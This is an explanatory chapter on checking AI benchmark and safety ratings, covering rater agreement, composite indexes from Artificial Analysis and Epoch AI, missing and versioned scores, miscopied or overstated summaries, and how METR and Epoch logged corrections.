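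Agreement also depends on what material the raters see. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 publicly available AI agents on how well their developers had built in reliability and safety. Language models rated up to 40 features of each agent using a selection of its code and documentation. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7.

When new judges received the same selection of files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a comparison where the selection had changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same, which was no better than chance. The ratings still agreed well where both sets of judges had given one. But judges left a feature unrated if they hadn't seen the relevant file, and a single missing rating could decide the level. In the main results, 12 of the 30 agents had no definite level for this reason, although the files existed.

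This is a small study of a new grading method that nobody has yet validated, and its judges were models from one family, which may share blind spots. It doesn't show how human experts would behave. But the mechanism would also apply to people, since a reviewer can't give credit for a document that isn't in the file. All the Institute's reviewers worked from the same grading sheets, so close agreement among them would show that the sheets support the grades, but not that a different team collecting its own evidence would reach the same grades.

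### When two ratings share their evidence

The same problem arises when two published ratings agree. The nonprofit SaferAI also rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. In a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks using 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

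The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, and their names, from SaferAI. SaferAI also gave the Institute the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The Institute's reviewers did the grading, so the two organisations make separate judgements. If both rank the same company first, that is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on SaferAI's weights. It is much weaker evidence that the company's framework is the best, because both may have missed the same document or believed the same false statement.

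The Existential Safety domain also draws on AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks companies' safety research. The Institute started with AI Lab Watch's list of publications, then added newer research and companies the list didn't cover. AI Lab Watch had last updated its site in September 2025. If its list omitted an earlier paper, the Index may have omitted that paper too.

Before treating two ratings as confirmation of each other, a checker should find out where the evidence for each came from, who chose the criteria and who did the scoring. This is easy for the Index because the Institute names its sources. For example, a company's Current Harms grade is based partly on its HELM Safety score, so someone who cites both is partly counting the same test twice.

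## Checking a composite index built from many benchmarks

A composite index follows a formula, so a checker who has the benchmark results can recalculate it. But the total also depends on several decisions the publisher made beforehand. Artificial Analysis describes its decisions in its methodology, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* and *Overview* describe those behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Decision | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
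|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 9 | 41 |
| Scaling | Percentages, with one rating converted to a percentage | One scale for models and benchmarks, fixed by two reference models |
| Weights | Chosen by the publisher | None set by hand, since each benchmark's influence follows from the fit |
| Missing results | Retries failed questions up to 30 times and withholds results that lasting failures have distorted | Uses the available scores, but requires at least four between 10% and 90% |
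| Testing | Artificial Analysis runs the tests | Epoch uses a regularly updated set of results, so a checker has to trace who measured each one |

### A weighted mean: the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis multiplies each component score by its weight and adds up the results:

index = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … (the weights add up to 100%)

| Category (25% each) | Components |
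|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% and non-hallucination 5%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most components are already percentages. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, instead produces an Elo rating, which comes from comparing models' work head to head. Artificial Analysis converts it as follows:

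score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5 points on this component and 0.75 points on the index. If the formula divided by 1000, the same lead would count twice as much. So the choice of scale acts as a second weight that isn't in the list of weights.

How much a component matters also depends on how far apart the models score on it. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Artificial Analysis published the weights, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares the two models on many of the components, so a checker can work out where most of the gap comes from.

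| Component | Weight in version 4.3 | Astra's lead over Sol | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucination | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19.2 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | About 90 Elo | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | About 9 points | 0.4 |
| Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

These contributions add up to 5.9 points, assuming version 4.3 converted Elo ratings the way the current version does. Astra also lost a little on GDPval-AA, another test of office work. The published totals are rounded, so the true gap could be from 5 to 7 points, which is consistent with the calculated sum. Non-hallucination contributed the most despite its small weight, because the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra.

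### A fitted model: the Epoch index

Epoch assumes that each model has a single ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. It estimates all of these together from the results, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

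*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compares the method to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. This also makes it possible to track progress over years, as new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch owns and runs the index independently.

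Describing a model by a single ability is a simplification. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

The method also has trouble with models that get everything right or everything wrong, because any sufficiently high or low ability would fit their results. AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* fits a similar statistical model to the results of 81 AI systems on 400 harmful requests. One system had the same result on every item, so its estimated ability had no limit. Epoch's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% avoids this problem, but it would exclude many models from an index of safety tests on which most models score close to 100%.

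### What to do about a missing result

Suppose model X scores 90 and 60 on two tests and has no result for a third, while model Y scores 80, 70 and 40. Which model ranks higher depends on how the publisher handles the missing result.

| Method | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available scores | 75.0 | 63.3 | X |
| Use only the tests both models took | 75.0 | 75.0 | Tie |
| Count the missing result as zero | 50.0 | 63.3 | Y |
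| Estimate the missing result with a simple fitted model | 64.8 | 63.3 | X |

Averaging the available scores is the least fair method here because it penalizes Y for taking a hard test that X skipped. The two models tie on the tests they share, so X would have the higher average across all three only if it beat Y's score of 40 on the third.

The fitted model estimates that score by first converting each score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale X leads by 0.81 on the first test and trails by 0.44 on the second, an average lead of 0.18. Adding this to Y's log-odds on the third test gives X an estimated score of 44.5. X comes out slightly ahead because moving from 80 to 90 halves the errors, so it counts for more than moving from 60 to 70. This version assumes that all benchmarks have the same slope. Epoch also estimates the slope and noise of each benchmark,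 and would exclude both models for having too few scores.

The best way to handle a missing result depends on why it is missing. If the tester hasn't run the test yet, counting it as zero is much too harsh. If the developer withheld a bad result, the statistical estimate is probably too generous, because it is based on the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the AI model's ability.

A total may itself also be an estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the first Muse Spark a score of 31 with an asterisk meaning "estimated", which a news story could easily omit.

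Some publishers even change the weights from model to model. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a personal website, averages other people's indexes and gives Epoch's this weight:

weight = 30% × (1 − width of the model's confidence interval / spread of all the scores)

If the scores spread over 40 points, a model with an interval 4 points wide gets a weight of 27%, and one with an interval 10 points wide gets 22.5%. Giving uncertain scores less weight is sensible, but the two models' totals then come from different formulas.

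### Scores from different versions

On September 2, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave Meta's new model a score of 62 on the index. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. Muse Spark's higher score doesn't mean it was the better model, because the publisher had by then replaced version 4.1.1 of the index with 4.2, 4.3 and then 5.

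| Model at maximum effort | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | 37 |

Muse Spark scores 37 on the same version of the index on which Opus 5.5 scores 58. Scores can't be converted between versions by adding or subtracting a fixed number, because Astra gained 4 points from version 4.3 to version 5 while Muse Spark lost 11.

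Index scores are often published without a version number. Astra's 61 appears in an Artificial Analysis statement that Willison quoted on September 3. Neither that quotation nor the Muse Spark announcement gives a version. Readers can identify the version behind the 61 from the publisher's version history, which dates version 4.2 to September 4. For the 37, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* lists the component tests, which match version 5.

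The same mistake can make a better model look worse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index with 65. Fable 5.1 had 66 on version 4.1.1, but at most 58 when version 5 came out, because 58 was the highest score at that point.

Epoch's scores can change without a new version or a new test. Its tables list OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. New results for other models can change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which then changes o1's estimated ability. The scale can also shift, because Epoch always sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

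index = 130 + 20 × (model − Sonnet) / (GPT-5 − Sonnet)

Suppose the raw estimates are 1.0 for Sonnet, 2.2 for a third model and 3.0 for GPT-5. The third model's index is then 142.0. If new results raise GPT-5's estimate to 3.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the third model falls to 141.4, although nothing about it has changed. For o1, a change of 0.4 corresponds to about 2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and less than 1 on WeirdML. Such shifts matter only if someone compares two close models using scores from different editions of the index.

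Two publishers can also use the same name for different scales. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that version's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

### How far rankings move

Comparing versions of an index shows how much its ranking depends on the publisher's choices. In version 4.1.1, the smallest recent change, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2.

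The September updates changed the tests and weights, and had a much larger effect.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |

Astra went from joint last of these six models to joint first. The other five stayed in the same order, except that Fable 5 and Muse Spark were no longer tied.

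Part of Astra's rise came from the change in weights. Version 4.1.1 gave 34% of the weight to two tests of agents, GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, and version 4.2 cut this to 15%. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, and Muse Spark had the best τ³-Banking score of any model. Version 4.2 also added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and Astra scored higher than Sol and Muse Spark on both.

Version 4.2 came out the day after Astra's launch, but the timing is weak evidence of favouritism. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Claude Fable 5.1 also stayed ahead of Astra on version 4.2. The timing is still a good reason to check whether a model leads on both versions.

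Version 5 widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model from 3 points to 12, but this counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer hadn't released the weights yet. Among models with released weights, the top score was 32, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), so that gap was 26 points. IT之家, a Chinese news site, argues that private questions removed gains that open models had made by optimising for public tests. That may be part of the reason, but version 5 also introduced new tasks and weightings, and these effects can't be separated using the total scores.

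If a publisher provides the component scores, a checker can recalculate the index with different weights. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes a safety index in which 65 points earn a B. The site describes four dimensions, but for the 15 models ranked third to seventeenth, the total equals the plain average of three scores. The next table shows what happens to four of these models if the first score counts for half and the other two for a quarter each.

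| Model | Three scores | Equal weights | First score counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59, 100, 68 | 75.7 (B) | 71.5 (B) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51, 87, 62 | 66.7 (B) | 62.8 (C) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48, 87, 64 | 66.3 (B) | 61.8 (C) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 50, 78, 67 | 65.0 (B) | 61.3 (C) |

With equal weights, the second score affects the order most because it varies most. It ranges from 68 to 100 across the 15 models, while the first ranges from 48 to 60 and the third from 62 to 71. Without the second score, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale would rise from 14th to joint eighth, but GPT-5.5 would still be first.

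### Why combine benchmarks at all?

Averaging reduces noise. If the errors in the components are independent, the error in the index is:

index error = √(weight₁² × error₁² + weight₂² × error₂² + …)

With the version 5 weights, independent errors of 3 points in every component partly cancel out, leaving an error of only about 1 point in the index. Errors that affect several tests at once don't cancel out, such as those from a shared marker. HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience both rely on a language model to mark answers, and if the same model is too lenient on both, their average will be too high.

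A small benchmark can still add noticeable error to a composite index. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and Astra's score of 63% on it has a standard error of nearly 6 points, which adds about 0.9 points to the error of the index. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra is too small to show which model is better, even though both were tested on the same tasks.

A composite is also harder to manipulate than a single test. A developer who gains 20 points by tuning a model to a test with a 5% weight raises the total by only 1 point. Artificial Analysis has gone further by raising the total weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. But outsiders can't rerun those tests.

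### What an outsider can check

1. Record the version, date, model and reasoning effort. The effort alone can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort.
2. Compare scores only within one version or edition. For older models, look up the current score instead of the one from the launch. To follow progress over time, use an index designed for it, such as Epoch's or the Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched with version 5.
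3. Recalculate the total from the components and weights. Allow for rounding, and for the fact that Artificial Analysis keeps the AA-Briefcase rating a model had when it joined the index, even if the published rating changes later.
4. Look for missing and estimated results, and calculate the total under each reasonable treatment.
5. Remove one component at a time, using (total − weight × score) / (1 − weight). Without Terminal-Bench, Astra's lead over Sol on version 4.3 shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, and without non-hallucination to 4.2. Removing both leaves 2.4, so the lead doesn't depend on these two tests alone.
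6. Try weights that suit the decision at hand. Artificial Analysis does this itself for several professions. If a model leads by 1 point overall, is 20 points ahead on one test and 10 behind on another, moving just over 3% of the weight from the first test to the second reverses the order.
7. For the Epoch index, check the 90% interval and save a copy of the edition. Epoch publishes its code, so a checker can refit the model without a particular benchmark or developer's results.
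8. Trace the components that contribute most to the conclusion back to their run records. If they are private, ask the publisher for item-level marks.

Artificial Analysis also announced a Safety Index on December 1, 2026, which combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Looking separately at how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones is especially important for this index, since a buyer may care much more about one error than the other.

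## How copying, summarising and late corrections introduce errors

A correct score can still be misreported after publication, when people copy it, shorten the explanation around it or keep using it after the tester has changed it. These errors are easy to find because the checker usually only has to compare two texts, but deciding which of them matter takes more thought.

### Five kinds of error

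The simplest error is a miscopied number or grade. Copying text from the PDF of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) can turn OpenAI's score of 2.31 into "2.ß1" and Alibaba Cloud's D- into "DÒ". Most people would notice "2.ß1", but a program that keeps only the characters it recognises as grades would turn "DÒ" into "D", which looks normal.

Headlines often drop a condition. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* refers to METR's 50% time horizon. The article explains that the model succeeds only about half the time on tasks of that length, but someone who reads only the headline would expect it to finish a 14-hour job reliably. In a note on such misreadings, METR (2026) also warns that the hours describe how much human work a task takes, not how long a model can work on its own.

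A claim can also grow stronger as it is repeated. In the detailed findings of its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer, who thought that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The report's key findings attribute this argument to "reviewers" and extend it to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributes it to "the panel", which has seven members.

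The claim became stronger mostly within the Institute's own report, so a checker who compared Axios only with the key findings would have missed most of the change. The detailed findings include separate criticisms of all four companies for weakening their pledges, so that part of the claim is better supported than the part about the effect on the industry.

The fourth kind of error is putting scores from different set-ups in one table, as OpenAI did when it listed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside a 7.8% from another harness. The fifth is keeping an old figure after its source has changed. The Future of Life Institute's full report introduces "the eight companies" and then lists nine, probably because the sentence was left over from the previous edition, which covered eight. The Institute's web page has the right number.

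### Where 40 technical reports got their comparison scores

Developers usually compare a new model with its competitors, but they don't always test the competitors themselves. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, drawn at random from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and eight reran every comparison model under one set-up. The two groups don't overlap in the study's item-by-item coding, so the remaining ten reports neither clearly copied scores nor reran every model.

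Even accurately copied scores can reverse a comparison if they come from different evaluation code. Someone who compared LLaMA-65B's MMLU score of 48.8 from the old leaderboard with Falcon-40B's 55.8 from the original code would conclude that Falcon led by 7 points, but Falcon trailed by almost 8 when both models were scored with the original code.

Sometimes copying is the only option, for instance when outsiders can't run a competitor's model. Türkoğlu recommends marking copied scores so that readers know which differences might come from the test procedure. Mistral 7B's developers reran all benchmarks with their own evaluation pipeline, according to the model's report. Rerunning is better than copying, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a developer's harness may suit its own model best. The gpt-oss models did badly in harnesses that didn't offer the tools they relied on.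 The most informative table would show both the competitor's published score and the rerun.

Four of the ten reports from 2025 reran everything, compared with four of the 28 from earlier years. These numbers are too small to show a trend. The sample also excludes models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, and doesn't cover developers who keep their weights private.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each read and coded all 40 reports, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. No person had checked the results when the study appeared. The study counted 22 reports with copied scores. The first two models agreed about copied scores in 33 reports. If they were right in all 33, the true count would be between 15 and 29, even if Grok decided the other seven wrongly. Copying is therefore common in this sample, though the exact count is less certain.

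### When a summary disagrees with its source

To find out whether a discrepancy matters, the checker can put the other value into the argument and see whether the conclusion changes.

| Statement | What the source shows | Does a conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| "No company exceeds C-" in Existential Safety (Summer 2026) | The highest grade is D+ | No, it is still the weakest domain |
| No company scored above a D in that domain | True of Winter 2025, false of Summer 2026 | Yes, if the question is whether anyone improved |
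| "The panel" said that companies had undermined safety frameworks | The detailed findings quote one reviewer, about Anthropic | Yes, if someone cites it as the shared view of seven experts |
| The Evaluation Cards abstract gives 101,843 results | The body gives 101,955 | No |
| The same abstract gives 10 interviews | The body gives 12 interviewees | No |

The statement about C- is true, because a D+ doesn't exceed a C-, but readers would assume that at least one company had received a C-. The sentence appears twice in the Future of Life Institute's full report, and also on the web page and in the two-page summary. Someone who checked it against another of the Institute's pages might therefore think they had confirmed it. eWeek correctly reported the grades on the scorecard, which were D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and D for Google DeepMind.

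If both leaders had a C-, the nine companies' average in this domain would still be well below their average in any other, so the slip doesn't affect the Institute's conclusion that the whole industry is weakest on existential safety. But it could mislead someone interested in a particular company. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is only 0.04 short of a B-, and raising one domain score by 0.24 would close that gap.

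The statement that nobody scored above a D comes from the previous edition. A repost of that report, the Future of Life Institute's *2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告* (2025), retains the original sentence, which adds "for the second consecutive edition". Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* correctly applies the statement to the winter results. Anyone who applied it to the summer results would miss that Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved up from D to D+. The increase is small and may only reflect slightly different grading by the reviewers, but it is the only one in the domain.

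The two totals in the paper by Reuel and colleagues differ by 112 results, or about 0.1%. Even if each of those results belonged to a separate combination of model, benchmark and metric, the paper's figure of 96.5% for missing settings would change by only about 0.2 percentage points. The two interview numbers may not conflict, because ten interviews can involve twelve people. A checker should still report such slips to the authors, since someone else may need the exact count.

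Summaries can also put evidence under the wrong heading without changing a number, an error that comparing numbers with the source would not reveal. Axios writes that the Institute's report credits companies for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) and for monitoring models' written reasoning. In the report's key findings, however, the reviewers question these approaches, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The findings list other efforts as constructive, such as Anthropic's classifiers and Meta's provisions on loss of control.

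### How often do copies and summaries go wrong?

The largest studies of this question come from medicine and journalism, not from AI evaluation.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources cited for them. Across about 32,000 quotations (claims that cite a source, whether or not they use its exact words), they estimated that 16.9% were wrong and that 8.0% contained a major error. They found no clear improvement over time.

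This is reasonable evidence that expert authors and peer review don't prevent citation errors. The error rate may not apply to benchmark scores. Copying 62.7% from a table is easier than summarising the findings of a clinical trial, but a score also depends on the harness, version and reasoning effort, which an author can leave out.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original, for example by turning "the treatment was effective in this trial" into "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

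They also compared machine-written summaries with human-written ones, and said the machine-written ones were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. But that figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the machine-written ones did, which is 2.7 times the share. The difference is still large, but someone who repeats "five times" may be strengthening a claim in the way the paper warns about.

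For AI evaluation, the kind of error matters more than the error rate. For example, "scored 80% on these 200 tasks in this harness" easily becomes "can do 80% of office work". The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and marked more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a serious problem with sources in 31% and a major problem with accuracy in 20%. The assistants had to find their own sources, so these figures include search errors that wouldn't occur if a user supplied the right document. The results are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot for a model's latest score than to someone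 who gives it a system card to summarise.

Türkoğlu's coding exercise is smaller but much closer to the task of extracting benchmark results. In it, two language models answered the same questions about the same 40 reports.

| Question about the report | Reports on which the models agreed |
|---|---|
| How much computing power did training use? | 95% |
| How many tokens did training use? | 93% |
| Did the developers rerun the comparison models? | 85% |
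| Did they copy comparison scores? | 82% |
| How fully did they describe the training data? | 75% |

The two models' answers matched most often on facts found in one place in a report, and less often on questions that required combining several passages or judging whether a description was complete. Matching answers could still be wrong, since both models may have made the same mistake, but where the answers differed, at least one must have been wrong.

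They were much less consistent when they had to choose what to include. Asked to list everything each report claimed as new, they found 104 claims between them, but only 51 appeared on both lists. If two machine-written summaries of a system card mention different results, each may have left something out.

Türkoğlu also required a word-for-word quotation and a page number for every answer. A script then searched the original for the quotation and downgraded the answer if it wasn't there. Anyone who uses a language model to collect scores can easily do the same. This check catches invented quotations, but not real quotations that don't support the answer, such as a score attributed to the wrong column of a table, so a person still has to look up the figures that matter.

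### METR's corrected time horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. According to METR (2026), the correction reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding where it crosses 50%. The mistake involved regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes and often makes it flatter. An invented example shows why this can matter so much. Suppose a model completes 75% of four-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to test it on. Then:

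horizon = 4 hours × 2^(ln 3 / slope)

The slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles, and ln 3 is the log-odds of 75%. The horizon is 8.6 hours with a slope of 1.0 and 10.4 hours with a flatter slope of 0.8. Replacing the flatter curve with the steeper one would cut the horizon by 17%, even though the model's task results would be the same.

Earlier models are less sensitive to this because they fail many of the available tasks, so there is plenty of data on both sides of the crossing point. There is much less data for recent models. In January, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31. It measured how long people took on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

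A checker who missed the correction could easily find an old figure. A copy of AI Newspaper Today's article from May 3 still gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six weeks after METR's post about the change. If the correction reduced this by the full 20%, the new figure would be 11.6 hours.

Whether that matters depends on the claim. AI Newspaper Today reports that time horizons double about every 123 days. At that rate, a 20% cut equals about 40 days of progress, so it hardly affects the conclusion that time horizons have been growing very fast. The cut is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval in January was 2.3 times the estimate.

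Comparisons between models are more vulnerable. A newer model with a corrected time horizon of 13 hours would look worse than Opus 4.6 at its uncorrected 14.5, even though the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 might be lower than 13. The version number doesn't distinguish corrected figures from uncorrected ones, because METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses the version 1.1 label that METR introduced in January. A checker therefore has to record the date too. The page links to the raw data and analysis code, so anyone can recalculate a figure instead of guessing how much of the 20% applies to it.

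METR announced the change openly, but a progress report by METR (2026) lists it among the organisation's publications as "a modelling error correction". That phrase doesn't refer to time horizons or give the size of the effect, so someone looking for changes to a particular score could miss it.

### Epoch's corrected FrontierMath problems

METR could apply its new calculation to existing results, but Epoch AI had to repair the test itself. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, or 42% of the original set. That set must therefore have had about 350 problems, of which about 203 stayed the same.

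How a checker can update an old score depends on what was wrong with each problem:

- If only the stored answer was wrong, the checker can mark the model's saved answer again.
- If the question itself changed, the model has to answer the new version.
- If Epoch removed the problem, the checker leaves it out for every model.

A checker needs item-level results to compare an old benchmark run with a new one on the problems that didn't change. There is no factor for converting an old percentage score into a new one.

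The errors may have hidden some of the models' ability. A wrong stored answer causes a correct solution to be marked wrong, so strong models tend to lose more points than weak ones. If all 147 affected problems had been impossible to answer correctly, no model could have scored more than 58% on the original set. The real limit was probably higher, since some of the errors may have been minor. Part of any increase from an old FrontierMath score to a new one could come from the repaired problems.

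Old scores are still easy to find. The 2025 news stories about OpenAI's o3, including those in Fortune and on BusinessGhana, give results from before the correction. They don't need changing, because they describe what testers reported at the time, but it would be an error to put o3's 25% or 10% in the same table as a score on the corrected set without a note. Epoch called the corrected set version 2, which makes this error easier to spot than it is with METR's correction.

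### How to log a correction

Replacing a published score without noting the change is the worst way to correct it, because readers who quoted the old figure would then appear to have made it up. This could have happened with OpenAI's edited launch post. Every Eval Ever, the community repository of evaluation results, has rules designed to prevent such silent changes. Batzner and colleagues treat an accepted result in its records as permanent, because changing it would invalidate any analysis that relied on it.

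| Situation | What happens to the old record | What else the project does |
|---|---|---|
| Small mistake, such as a typo in a model's name | It stays, with a link to its replacement | Adds a corrected record that links back |
| Record submitted by mistake or based on faulty data | It stays, with a "retracted" label and a short reason | Nothing further |
| Developers dispute a record that someone copied accurately | It stays, with a "disputed" label and a link to the discussion | Invites the developers to submit a new run |

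The third case is based on an example of a leaderboard using an outdated harness. Readers would be able to see both runs and the dispute.

These rules are largely untested. Batzner and colleagues describe correction and retraction as existing mechanisms in the main text, but in the appendix they call them a proposal and explain that no disputes had yet arisen. The labels appear in the repository, so a copy downloaded before a label was added won't have it. Anyone who works from a saved copy should look up the record again before publishing.

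The same approach works for a single organisation. Take Northfield, the invented developer whose model Larch scored 152 out of 190. Suppose it discovers that its grader had counted three failures as passes. Its log could look like this:

| | Original record | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Larch-01 | Larch-02 |
| Score | 152/190 = 80.0% | 149/190 = 78.4% |
| Link | Superseded by Larch-02 | Replaces Larch-01 |
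| Reason | Grader counted three failures as passes | Same runs, marked again |
| Date | First publication | Date of the correction |

The log should also state which conclusions change. Here, the composite index falls from 67.5 to 67.1 and Larch keeps its B. If the index had started at 65.2, the same correction would have lowered the grade to a C. In that case, Northfield would need to contact the ratings site directly, because whoever copied the 80.0% there has no particular reason to open the record again.
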